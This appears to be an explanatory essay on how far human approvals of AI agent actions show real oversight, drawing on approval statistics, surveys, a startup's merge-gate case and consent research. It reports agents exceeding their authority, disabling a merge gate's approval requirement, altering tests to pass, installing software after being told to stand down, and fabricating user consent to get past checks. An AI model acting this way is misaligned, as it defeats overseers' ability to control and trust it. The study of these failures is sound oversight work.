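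People may also adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues doubt the comparison, because search users evaluate pages, while agent users must authorise actions partway through a longer plan. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust.

The kind of task an overseer does seems to matter more than the fact that they are overseeing. Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at controlling the plant and thinking about it, so the most reliable systems may need the most operator training. Approvers get similar practice from work that requires a contribution, such as correcting a draft, choosing between two plans or recording a decision before seeing the agent's. Claude Code users reject a much higher share of plans than of commands, which is consistent with this.

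Such tasks take time that the agent was supposed to save. Bainbridge describes a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

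## Whether people examine what they approve

Studies of pilots, doctors and plant operators give reasons to expect careless approvals. Direct evidence about people who approve AI agents' actions is newer, and much of it comes from Claude Code. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Anthropic does not explain the rise. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have asked for fewer things worth refusing.

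These rates leave out actions users have told the agent not to ask about. Anthropic found that by June, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had a nearly equivalent rule for Python or Node programs. 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that a developer approves 97% of the harmless ones. The overall approval rate is 96.9% if the developer catches every dangerous request and 97.0% if the developer catches none. Distinguishing these cases requires showing the developer a dangerous request and seeing whether they approve it.

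### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded the answer, and nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved.

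The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have been a poor backup for auto mode. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Requiring both to approve a command before it ran would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

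The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but part of the drop could have another cause. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Breaks and shorter shifts would therefore have left most of the problem in place.

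The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful. They had no files or customers at stake, and they may have assumed that the test environment was disposable. In a survey of practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers also knew the code less well than its owner would, so they may not have recognized an odd command.

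Other features of the experiment should have helped the testers. People usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than an ordinary-looking one with a harmful side effect. It is hard to judge how far these influences cancel out, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of what engineers would catch on live systems they are responsible for. It is better evidence about people approving prompts for work they have no stake in. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead, so a repeat by someone else, with developers working on their own code, would be more useful than a larger version of the same study.

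### What one approval is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can turn these results into a measure of how much a single approval should reassure anyone. It starts with the odds that a request was dangerous before the person answered. It then multiplies them by the chance of approval for a dangerous request, divided by the chance of approval for a safe one:

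odds(dangerous | approved) = odds(dangerous) × P(approved | dangerous) ÷ P(approved | safe)

The multiplier would be 1 if approval told us nothing about danger and 0 if an approved request were certain to be safe. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Claude Code's overall approval rate of 97% is a reasonable stand-in for the rate on safe requests, since most requests are probably harmless. The multiplier is therefore 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.89.

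The last column of this table supposes that one request in 1,000 was dangerous to begin with:

| Who approved | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests approved | Multiplier | Dangerous requests among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, all sessions | 86.4% | about 97% | 0.89 | 1 in 1,120 |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | about 97% | 0.98 | 1 in 1,020 |
| Auto mode | 11% | 99.6% | 0.11 | 1 in 9,000 |

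The results are only illustrative because the inputs come from different groups. The first column of percentages comes from the testers, the 97% comes from ordinary users doing their own work, and auto mode's 99.6% comes from an earlier test on the work of Anthropic's staff.

The multiplier for the testers as a whole could not have been lower than 0.864, even if they had approved every safe request, which limits how much borrowing the 97% figure matters. Whether developers catch more dangerous commands on their own projects is a bigger uncertainty. A developer who refused half of all dangerous commands would have a multiplier of about 0.52, which would make their approval useful.

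Refusals are more informative than approvals. With the same inputs, a refusal multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by about 4.5, because the testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands while users refuse only about 3% of ordinary ones.

### What developers report about their own habits

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some gave more than one answer. One interviewee complained that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something." A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher.

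Many respondents said they check more closely when an action would write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%), or when a request is unexpected (63.6%). This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it would explain how someone could approve nearly everything and still check the risky requests carefully. But testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time. Paying special attention to deletions works only if the reader notices that the request is a deletion, and someone who has clicked through forty harmless prompts may not read far enough into the next one to see that.

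*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people who are careful with an agent's code are also careful with its actions. It surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half (105) said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write. Of these, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, but the survey was too small to distinguish that difference from chance.

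The 61% sounds worse than it is because it includes anyone who often approved at least one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. A developer who studied every deletion but often approved web requests without close review would count. For single types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Still, it is odd that developers were least careful about network access, since that is how private data leaves a computer.

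Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line records of code changes, less often skipped close review when approving four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It may also be that thorough people both inspect diffs and review actions closely.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, against 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who work on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. The survey cannot show why, but perhaps people in busy teams hear about more incidents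 and also have more prompts to get through. The results give little support to the idea that warning developers about incidents will make them read what they approve.

Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more of the requests that still needed their approval without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour. People may overstate their care, and they may not notice when it slips.

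Fewer careful approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. According to The Decoder, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

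Other evidence on that strategy is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely monitored while the agents worked. When they did look at an agent's log or reasoning, they mostly glanced at it. Watching also comes too late to prevent irreversible harm, such as a leaked password.

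### When reading would not have helped

A person can also read a prompt carefully and learn almost nothing from it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from wiped drives to leaked passwords. Some described actual harm, others an attack or a weakness that could lead to it. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, in two ways that sometimes overlapped:

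- In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, often after tiring of the prompts.
- In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files.

A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, has the kind of coverage gap that Zhang and colleagues measured. A developer could open the script before approving it, but doing so for every script might take as much work as doing the task by hand.

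People are far more likely to post about disasters than about uneventful sessions, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often approvals go wrong. They do suggest that inattention is only part of the problem. Users in the first group never saw a request, and users in the second saw one that told them too little, so training in reading prompts carefully would not have helped either group.

### Reading the request and approving it anyway

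Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, removed that obstacle by describing every action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. The 113 participants worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of emails, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's instructions required 11, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, which the paper calls overreach.

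Yan compared three ways of deciding:

- **Approving everything.** The 34 people in this group answered a prompt for all 18 actions.
- **Model review first.** A model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. This group had 44 people.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They then answered prompts for whatever fell under "ask".

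For each overreach action, the table gives the share of prompts that participants approved. In the third group, participants saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask" for that category.

| Overreach action | Approving everything | Model review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
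| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They stopped less mainly because they decided so little in advance. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later, and they usually approved the action when prompted. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved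 133 at the prompt.

Some of those approvals contradicted what the same people had said minutes earlier. Before the task, Yan asked participants how the assistant should handle a set of examples. People in the standing-rules group later received 56 prompts for overreach actions that they themselves had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

It is unclear why this group approved so readily. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. But people who chose "never" for a category were not counted in it, so those who still saw prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment ended, although the result was similar without them.

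The group with model review is the most relevant to companies that want a classifier to handle routine prompts and leave the serious ones to people. The model sent people every overreach action and only a minority of the routine ones. People still approved 46.1% of the overreach actions, no better than the group that had to answer all 18 prompts. Fewer prompts might prevent fatigue over a working day, which a session this short can't test. But the result suggests that picking out the right request is not enough if the person sees no reason to refuse it.

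Overreach is also a milder problem than danger. Many participants may have been glad to have the flight confirmed, and none of them stood to lose real money or privacy. An approval in this study could be a considered decision to accept an unrequested favour. This matters to anyone reading the record, because the person may have examined the action closely and approved it for reasons unrelated to safety.

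In Yan's study, people who answered every prompt approved 40.3% of the overreach actions and 94.1% of the required ones. By Bayes' rule, an approval therefore multiplied the odds that an action was overreach by about 0.43. Overreach made up 39% of the requests but only 21% of the actions they approved. They took about eight seconds per decision.

This is much better than the testers' 0.89, possibly because the descriptions were in plain language, the session ended after 18 prompts, and more than a third of the requests gave people something to object to. Developers have none of these advantages on an ordinary day. The two studies also measured different things, so we can't tell from the figures which advantage mattered most. But they show that a non-expert's quick approval can be informative when the person understands the request.

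### Plans, tests and finished code

Plans have some of the same advantages. They appear less often than permission prompts and use ordinary language. Claude Code users reject 39% of them. A rejection may only mean that the developer prefers another approach, but even that requires having read some of the plan. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described long exchanges with an agent about a plan, in which they asked why it proposed two classes or why it had laid out the folders in a certain way.

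Some of these developers then judged the finished work by the quality of the plan, as if the agent must have followed it. One looked at the plan and the end result and said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." But agents do not always keep to earlier decisions. Another participant had seen them make an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forget it hours later and make a different one. That developer now relies on detailed specifications and task lists, which work only if the agent follows them. Careful approval of a plan is good evidence about the plan, but weaker evidence about the code and weaker still about the commands the agent ran while writing it.

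Similarly, when the agent's code passed its tests, developers often took this as a guarantee that the code was correct and did not read it closely. One argued that if people made sure the tests were right, nobody would need to look at the code. That is reasonable for someone who has examined the tests, but agents often write those too. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include cases of agents altering a test to make it pass instead of fixing the program.

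How closely developers reviewed finished code varied with what they expected to happen next. Developers building a quick demonstration let the agent work freely. Those changing an established system were sometimes stricter with it than they would be with a colleague. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," said one, who expected to be asked in meetings exactly how the code worked. This lends some support to the accountability argument, since the prospect of having to explain the code made at least one person read it.

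Even a full reading has limits. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit." Reviewers also have to start again whenever the agent fixes a fault, because it may have changed other things too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

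The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which are easier to check than the work that agents now do overnight. Developers are probably more tempted now to rely on a plan or passing tests.

On this evidence, reviewers examine plans carefully, and they do the same with code when they know the system and expect to be held responsible for it. Developers say they also examine deletions and other risky commands, but Anthropic's experiment gives reason to doubt that they reliably notice them. Routine permission prompts get the least attention, especially late in a long session. Without other evidence that the person looked, approval of such a prompt is very little evidence that the action was safe.

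## What later readers infer from an approval record

A manager, auditor or deployment program that relies on an approval usually has only the record of it, which doesn't show how carefully the approver looked. At Bashi AI, a London startup, the record didn't even show whether a person had made the decision. Manji, the company's technical lead, traced its approvals through GitHub's data and the saved transcripts of agent sessions.

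### The merge gate at Bashi AI

Bashi AI builds software that reads a borrower's financial documents and drafts a credit memo for lenders. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents, so the company began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. It chose to offer a second reviewer as evidence of control, though SOC 2 does not require one. Its merge gate let a change into the main version of the code only if an account other than the author's had approved it and a required test had passed.

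The engineering team has three people, and agents do much of the work. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One kept track of the work and merged pull requests, another reviewed pull requests and passed on approvals, and others wrote code. None had its own GitHub account. They used Manji's, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the gate's settings. The two engineers ran agents through their own accounts.

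An engineer's change could therefore go through the gate like this:

1. The engineer's agent writes the change, and the engineer's account opens a pull request.
2. One of Manji's sessions reads the change and confirms that the tests passed on the latest version.
3. The session submits an approval through Manji's account. Manji may have made the decision or left it to the session.
4. Another session merges the change, again through Manji's account.

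GitHub then shows a change by one colleague and an approval by another.

The company merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji linked 657 of them to agents, 229 through explicit markers and 428 because they came unmarked from the account the sessions used. Excluding a bot's automatic updates, Manji checked whether each merge had a valid approval and a passing test, both completed beforehand and for the exact version merged. Up to 27 September, while administrators could still merge without approval, only 103 of 391 merges met that standard. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main version met it.

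For 71 of those 263 merges, or 27%, the only valid approval came from Manji's account. The transcripts show that from 28 September onwards, agent sessions submitted every approval that account gave to a colleague's pull request. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on it, yet GitHub displayed what looked like one colleague checking another's work.

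Manji made some of the decisions on those 71 changes and had a session relay them, but left others to sessions told to review the code critically. Nobody recorded which were which, so the decider is unknown for all 71 approvals. GitHub's entries would be the same whether Manji had studied most of the changes or hardly any. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

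The other 192 merges relied on an engineer's approval, but they are not a reliable sample of purely human review. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and one engineer reported using agents to read changes and draft reviews.

One small startup cannot show how common this problem is. Manji also directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper. But the problem could arise in any team whose agents use people's logins. Chung and Hassan, whom Manji cites, studied 29,585 agent pull requests in public repositories and noted a similar gap between who carries out a merge and who decides on it.

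### Conditions, versions and test results that went missing

Just after the study period, one of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition": somebody had to fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to correct one of them.

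A colleague reading the engineer's comments would have seen the condition, but the wording failed because the merge gate checks only whether the reviewer approved. Manji advises putting a condition in a request for changes, so that the gate does not count the review as an approval.

An approval can also remain in place after the code it refers to has changed. When new commits arrived on a protected branch, GitHub cancelled the earlier approvals, 106 of them between 28 September and 16 October. This affected a quarter of the pull requests that people or their agents had opened. In 26 cases, somebody had added new commits on top of the approved version. In the rest, the branch had changed through an update from the main branch or a rewrite of its history. All but one of the affected pull requests got a new approval before merging, so binding each approval to a version mostly worked.

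However, the new approval may involve less reading than the cancelled one. One engineer described re-approving an unchanged set of edits as "close to zero effort". A later reader sees an approval of the final version, possibly given in seconds, and may not realise that the careful review happened earlier. The cancelled approvals also remain in the history, so anyone who exports the data and counts every approval will overstate how many were valid.

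GitHub cancelled outdated approvals only on branches the company had protected. On 14 October, agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the one below. An engineer approved all eight within about ten minutes, with a written review for each. One of Manji's sessions then merged the upper seven, from the top down, in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request beneath it, so six of the seven were merged on approvals of earlier versions. The tests on the new versions had not started.

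Those tests later passed, and the combined change needed a new approval and test before it could enter the main version. Manji considers this a reasonable way to combine a stack, and it broke none of the company's rules. But the history lists seven merges by the technical lead, six of them on outdated approvals. The final approval covers 1,325 changed lines across 56 files, and no field shows whether the engineer reviewed the combined change as closely as its separate parts.

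The company's own log also contained a plain error. On 1 October, a script merged four pull requests that it had recorded as passing their tests. Three had failed the required test, and the test had not started for the fourth, so anyone who consulted the log would have wrongly believed that all four had passed. The script had read each pull request's combined status instead of the required test's result. That test was also failing on the main version that day because it depended on the date, so the failures do not show that the changes were faulty.

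The gate would normally have blocked those merges, but agents had been turning off its enforcement for individual merges during urgent security work. Two days earlier, a script had set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds later. Every change to the gate that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session. GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules, so an auditor who opened it a week later would have seen the gate in force and no sign of these changes.

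### When a review changed the outcome

Human review did sometimes catch problems. One agent-built pull request had passed the automatic checks, but when an engineer ran its tests five times, one test failed in three of the runs. The engineer called the passing result "green by luck", and a fix went in before the merge.

Both engineers told Manji that review was useful when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines, such as real financial data or extreme values. They said it added little when they only read the changed lines or repeated what the automatic checks had already shown. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, one rated their agreement at three out of five and the other at four. Because these accounts come from two people who report to Manji, they illustrate how reviewers may work but cannot show how well review works in general.

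It is hard to tell from GitHub which kind of review took place. Reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests after the team began working under the gate, up from 2.7%. Some reviewers did object, but these figures don't show how closely anyone read the other pull requests.

People who see that someone reviewed a change often assume that the reviewer looked for bugs. In an older study that Farrag and Saber cite, Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft by subject and found that 14% were about defects and 29% suggested improvements to the code. These figures don't measure how hard reviewers looked for bugs, since code with few bugs would also get few comments about them. But they suggest that finding bugs was only part of what reviewers did, even before AI agents were involved.

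### What an auditor could learn from GitHub

Manji matched the questions an auditor might ask with the fields that GitHub provides:

| Question | What GitHub records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The account, its verdict and the time | Whether a person or an agent decided, and whether an agent submitted the verdict |
| Did the team merge the approved version? | The version named in the approval and the final version of the pull request | For a stack, how closely anyone reviewed the combined change |
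| Did the required test pass first? | The version tested, the result, and the start and finish times | What the test contained at that time |
| Did anything bypass the gate? | The current protection settings | Past settings, and merges into unprotected branches |
| Who merged the change? | The account and the time | Whether a person, a script or an agent did it, and on whose instruction |

Manji could find the stack merges and the false test results because GitHub's records are good evidence of versions and times, but they are poor evidence of the judgement behind an approval. Manji expects an auditor to sample changes to the live product and read the agent-submitted approvals as the technical lead's own. No auditor has examined them yet, and Bashi AI intends to disclose the practice in the description it gives its auditor. If a company didn't disclose it, an auditor couldn't detect it from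 the approval entries alone.

Tools also differ in how they attribute agents' work. According to Farrag and Saber, GitHub's Copilot lists itself as the author of its commits and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code can post replies to reviewers under the user's GitHub account, and only a label in the text shows that an agent wrote them. A reader used to Copilot's convention could therefore mistake Claude's reply for the user's.

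GitHub's audit log has a field that indicates whether an AI agent performed an action, but the field is reliable only if GitHub can recognize the agent. Cursor's automations can approve pull requests. They run under the login of the person who set them up, or under a shared service account once a team takes them over. Farrag and Saber found no documentation stating that GitHub would mark that service account as an agent.

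### Separate accounts and a stated meaning

Manji's main recommendation is to record who decided as well as which account acted. Agents should have their own identities, and only people should hold the credentials that count for approval. An approval in Manji's name would then have to come from a login that no agent could use. A note saying "Adam approved this" would not be enough if an agent could write it.

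Giving an agent its own GitHub account is not enough to stop it from approving changes, because permission to open pull requests also includes permission to submit reviews. Manji suggests requiring approval from a listed "code owner" and putting only people on the list. Agents could then comment on and review code, but their approvals would not meet the requirement.

Agents should also lose the power to change the gate, because written instructions did not reliably restrain them. In August, a session told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Of the 45 standing corrections the team wrote for its agents between 21 September and 8 October, 35 existed only as text, and software fully enforced only three.

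These measures would show that a person approved the changes, which the 71 entries cannot show now, but not that the person paid attention. Manji's account approved about five of those changes a day over the two weeks. A technical lead could study five changes a day or click through them in a minute, and the record would look the same either way, even if the agent had a separate account.

Manji therefore also wants teams to state what a person's approval means. One of the Bashi AI engineers has review agents read the changes and run the tests, then checks their findings and decides whether to accept the work. By approving a change, that engineer confirms that the agents' findings are valid and the change is acceptable, but does not claim to have read every line. A typed approval could store this meaning with each decision, but even a sentence in the team's written policy would stop an auditor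 from assuming more. The meaning can change as reviewers' habits do, so Manji suggests periodically asking them what they read and what they leave to the agents.

Most of this is still untested. Three days after the study period ended, agents at Bashi AI were still using Manji's account.

### Automated readers that find too much consent

A classifier that decides whether a user has authorised an agent's action must interpret ordinary language, which is harder than checking a single field, as a merge gate does. In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions with the company's staff. In each case, Claude had been trying to help but had gone beyond what the user wanted, and either an employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards.

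The classifier let through 17% of the actions, or about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force push, but then treated something else in the session as the user's consent.

Sometimes the classifier mistook a related request for approval. A user who writes "Clean up the PR" wants a tidier pull request, but has not mentioned overwriting the branch's history with a force push. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic calls such requests and approvals "approval-shaped evidence". The classifier found this evidence but did not check whether the user had consented to the damage that the particular action could do.

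Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. People give instructions loosely and expect an agent to fill in the details, so a classifier that required explicit permission for every step would block a lot of work that users plainly wanted. Claude Code now requires users to name the branch before a force push, which is practical for one well-known danger but would be tiresome for every command.

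Agents can also make this mistake about their own users. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a research project in which the principal investigator asked an agent, "Any insights from today?" The agent reported a configuration problem in the project's software and recommended fixing it with a tool from some forwarded material. The investigator, who was bilingual, replied "continué", a word they normally used to mean "keep talking".

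The agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started in the same turn, before the investigator could object. A second agent, which oversaw the first, had told it to stand down. The paper accepts that "continué" was ambiguous and might have sounded like mild support. That ambiguity was a reason to ask before installing, especially while the order to stand down was still in force.

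The agent's sentence also made the record more misleading. Anyone who later searched the log for evidence of consent would find the words "with your approval", written by the agent seeking it. They would see how weak the approval was only if they read the previous message and knew how the investigator used a Spanish word.

### Approvals that change between agents

Pipelines often have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among subagents. A subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of a user's message, as Anthropic explains, so it cannot tell from the message's position whether the user asked for something or the orchestrator added it.

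Suppose a user writes, "We're running out of disk space, can you help?" The orchestrator decides that old backups are the best thing to remove and tells a subagent to delete every backup from before June. A rule requiring explicit permission would stop the orchestrator, because the user never mentioned backups. But the rule wouldn't stop the subagent, because the orchestrator gave it a clear, specific instruction in the place where a user's instructions normally appear. Claude Code's check before each handoff is meant to catch such cases.

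An orchestrator can even misstate what the user said. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions from the company's own use of Fable 5.1, the model worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

In one case, a user had typed only "post". A subagent refused to publish a code review because a message from another agent is not a person's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with an instruction that was written as though it came from the user and falsely claimed that the user had written the review. Auto mode blocked the command. The first subagent's rule was sensible, but it could not protect against an orchestrator that posed as the user. Software outside both agents would have to establish who sent the message.

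In another case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 satisfied the check by quoting words the user had never written. A later reader would have seen a specific approval, apparently in the user's own words, which looks like stronger evidence than the bare "approved" in most logs.

The 0.01% figure is reassuring about how often this happens overall, since it means fewer than one completion in 10,000. But many completions probably involve no approval at all, so the rate among cases where an agent needed approval and lacked it could be much higher. The figure also leaves out anything the monitoring missed. However, it covers every kind of attempt to work around the safety checks, and false claims about the user are only some of those.

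Anthropic adds that Fable 5.1 may be slightly more likely than earlier models to distort a user's intentions when it instructs subagents. Anthropic cannot be sure, because it had also changed its safeguards and the instructions for subagents. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards. In separate tests, it accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. An orchestrator could more easily mislead a subagent that had this tendency.

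OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of a related problem, how often a model goes beyond what it has permission to do. The model faced a difficult or impossible task and could exceed its authorised target to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards that customers get, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

The improvement looks smaller in conditions closer to ordinary work. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra misbehaved only two to three times less often than Sol in realistic work environments. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. It also acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show.

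The LessWrong post also reports that when other agents on a message board gave harmful instructions, Sol complied 52% of the time and Astra never did. This suggests developers can train a model to treat another agent's messages with suspicion. But a subagent has to follow most of its orchestrator's instructions to be useful, and an instruction based on an exaggerated approval may look harmless.

None of OpenAI's figures counts misread approvals separately. An agent can exceed its authorised scope whether it believes it has permission or knows it has none. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation group METR, focuses on agents that clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of its 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, such as steps to avoid detection. The catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed and documented, so it cannot show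 how often agents behave this way.

An agent's own account of an approval is weak evidence, because an agent that has exceeded its permission may also be the one that reports what the user allowed. Even without deception, an agent can copy an error into the history that people later consult. At Bashi AI, agents helped write the change log, including the entries for the four merges with false test results. Manji therefore used the log only for dates and causes, and checked every gate result against GitHub's own records.

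## How consent forms, affidavits and audit opinions were over-read

Courts, regulators and investors relied on signatures long before software teams had agents to approve, and they ran into similar trouble. In three older settings, a signature came to stand for more than the signer had done or meant:

| What people signed | What they had usually done | What others took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| "I agree" to a website's terms | Clicked a button without reading | Consent to every clause |
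| An affidavit in a foreclosure case | Signed one of a large batch without opening the loan file | Somebody had checked the debt |
| An audit opinion on a company's accounts | Tested samples and looked for large errors | The company is honest and sound |

### Terms that nobody reads

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The biggest lie on the Internet*, invited 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms of service allowed it to share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. The terms would have taken at least 15 minutes to read in full, but students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% accepted. A "quick join" option let students skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. The clauses about data sharing and the child were missed by 98% of students.

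The students had little at stake, and anyone who noticed the clause about the child could have taken it for a joke. But older people were not much more careful. In a 2022 follow-up, 83% of 500 adults aged 50 and over accepted terms that obliged them to give up a body part, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*.

Students who refused NameDrop's terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted. Even those who refused spent far less than 15 minutes, but the difference suggests that a refusal is better evidence of reading than an acceptance, as it was with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

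People may also accept a request because it looks like others they have accepted. Böhme and Köpsell (*Trained to accept?*, 2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent request. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. The more the request resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. They judged how much thought people gave the request from how long they took to answer and whether they opened the online help, both indirect signs. They suggest that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to click. Developers who see the same style of permission prompt all day may be trained in a similar way.

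People may not remember what they chose. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, tested requests to use cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. Participants who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than a control group did. They were also less able to recall their choice and regretted it more often, though the website's record would still show clear consent.

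### What courts make of a click

American courts generally treat a user as bound by a website's terms, even unread ones, if the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user unambiguously agreed. If reading were required, anyone could escape a contract by choosing not to read it.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied both tests strictly in *Chabolla v. ClassPass*. ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes, had resumed charging Katherine Chabolla after a pause during the pandemic. She sued, and the company replied that she had agreed to settle disputes through private arbitration. Its website used a "sign-in wrap". Mondaq explains that a "clickwrap" has a checkbox or button that clearly indicates agreement, while a sign-in wrap links to the terms and warns that some other action may bind the user.

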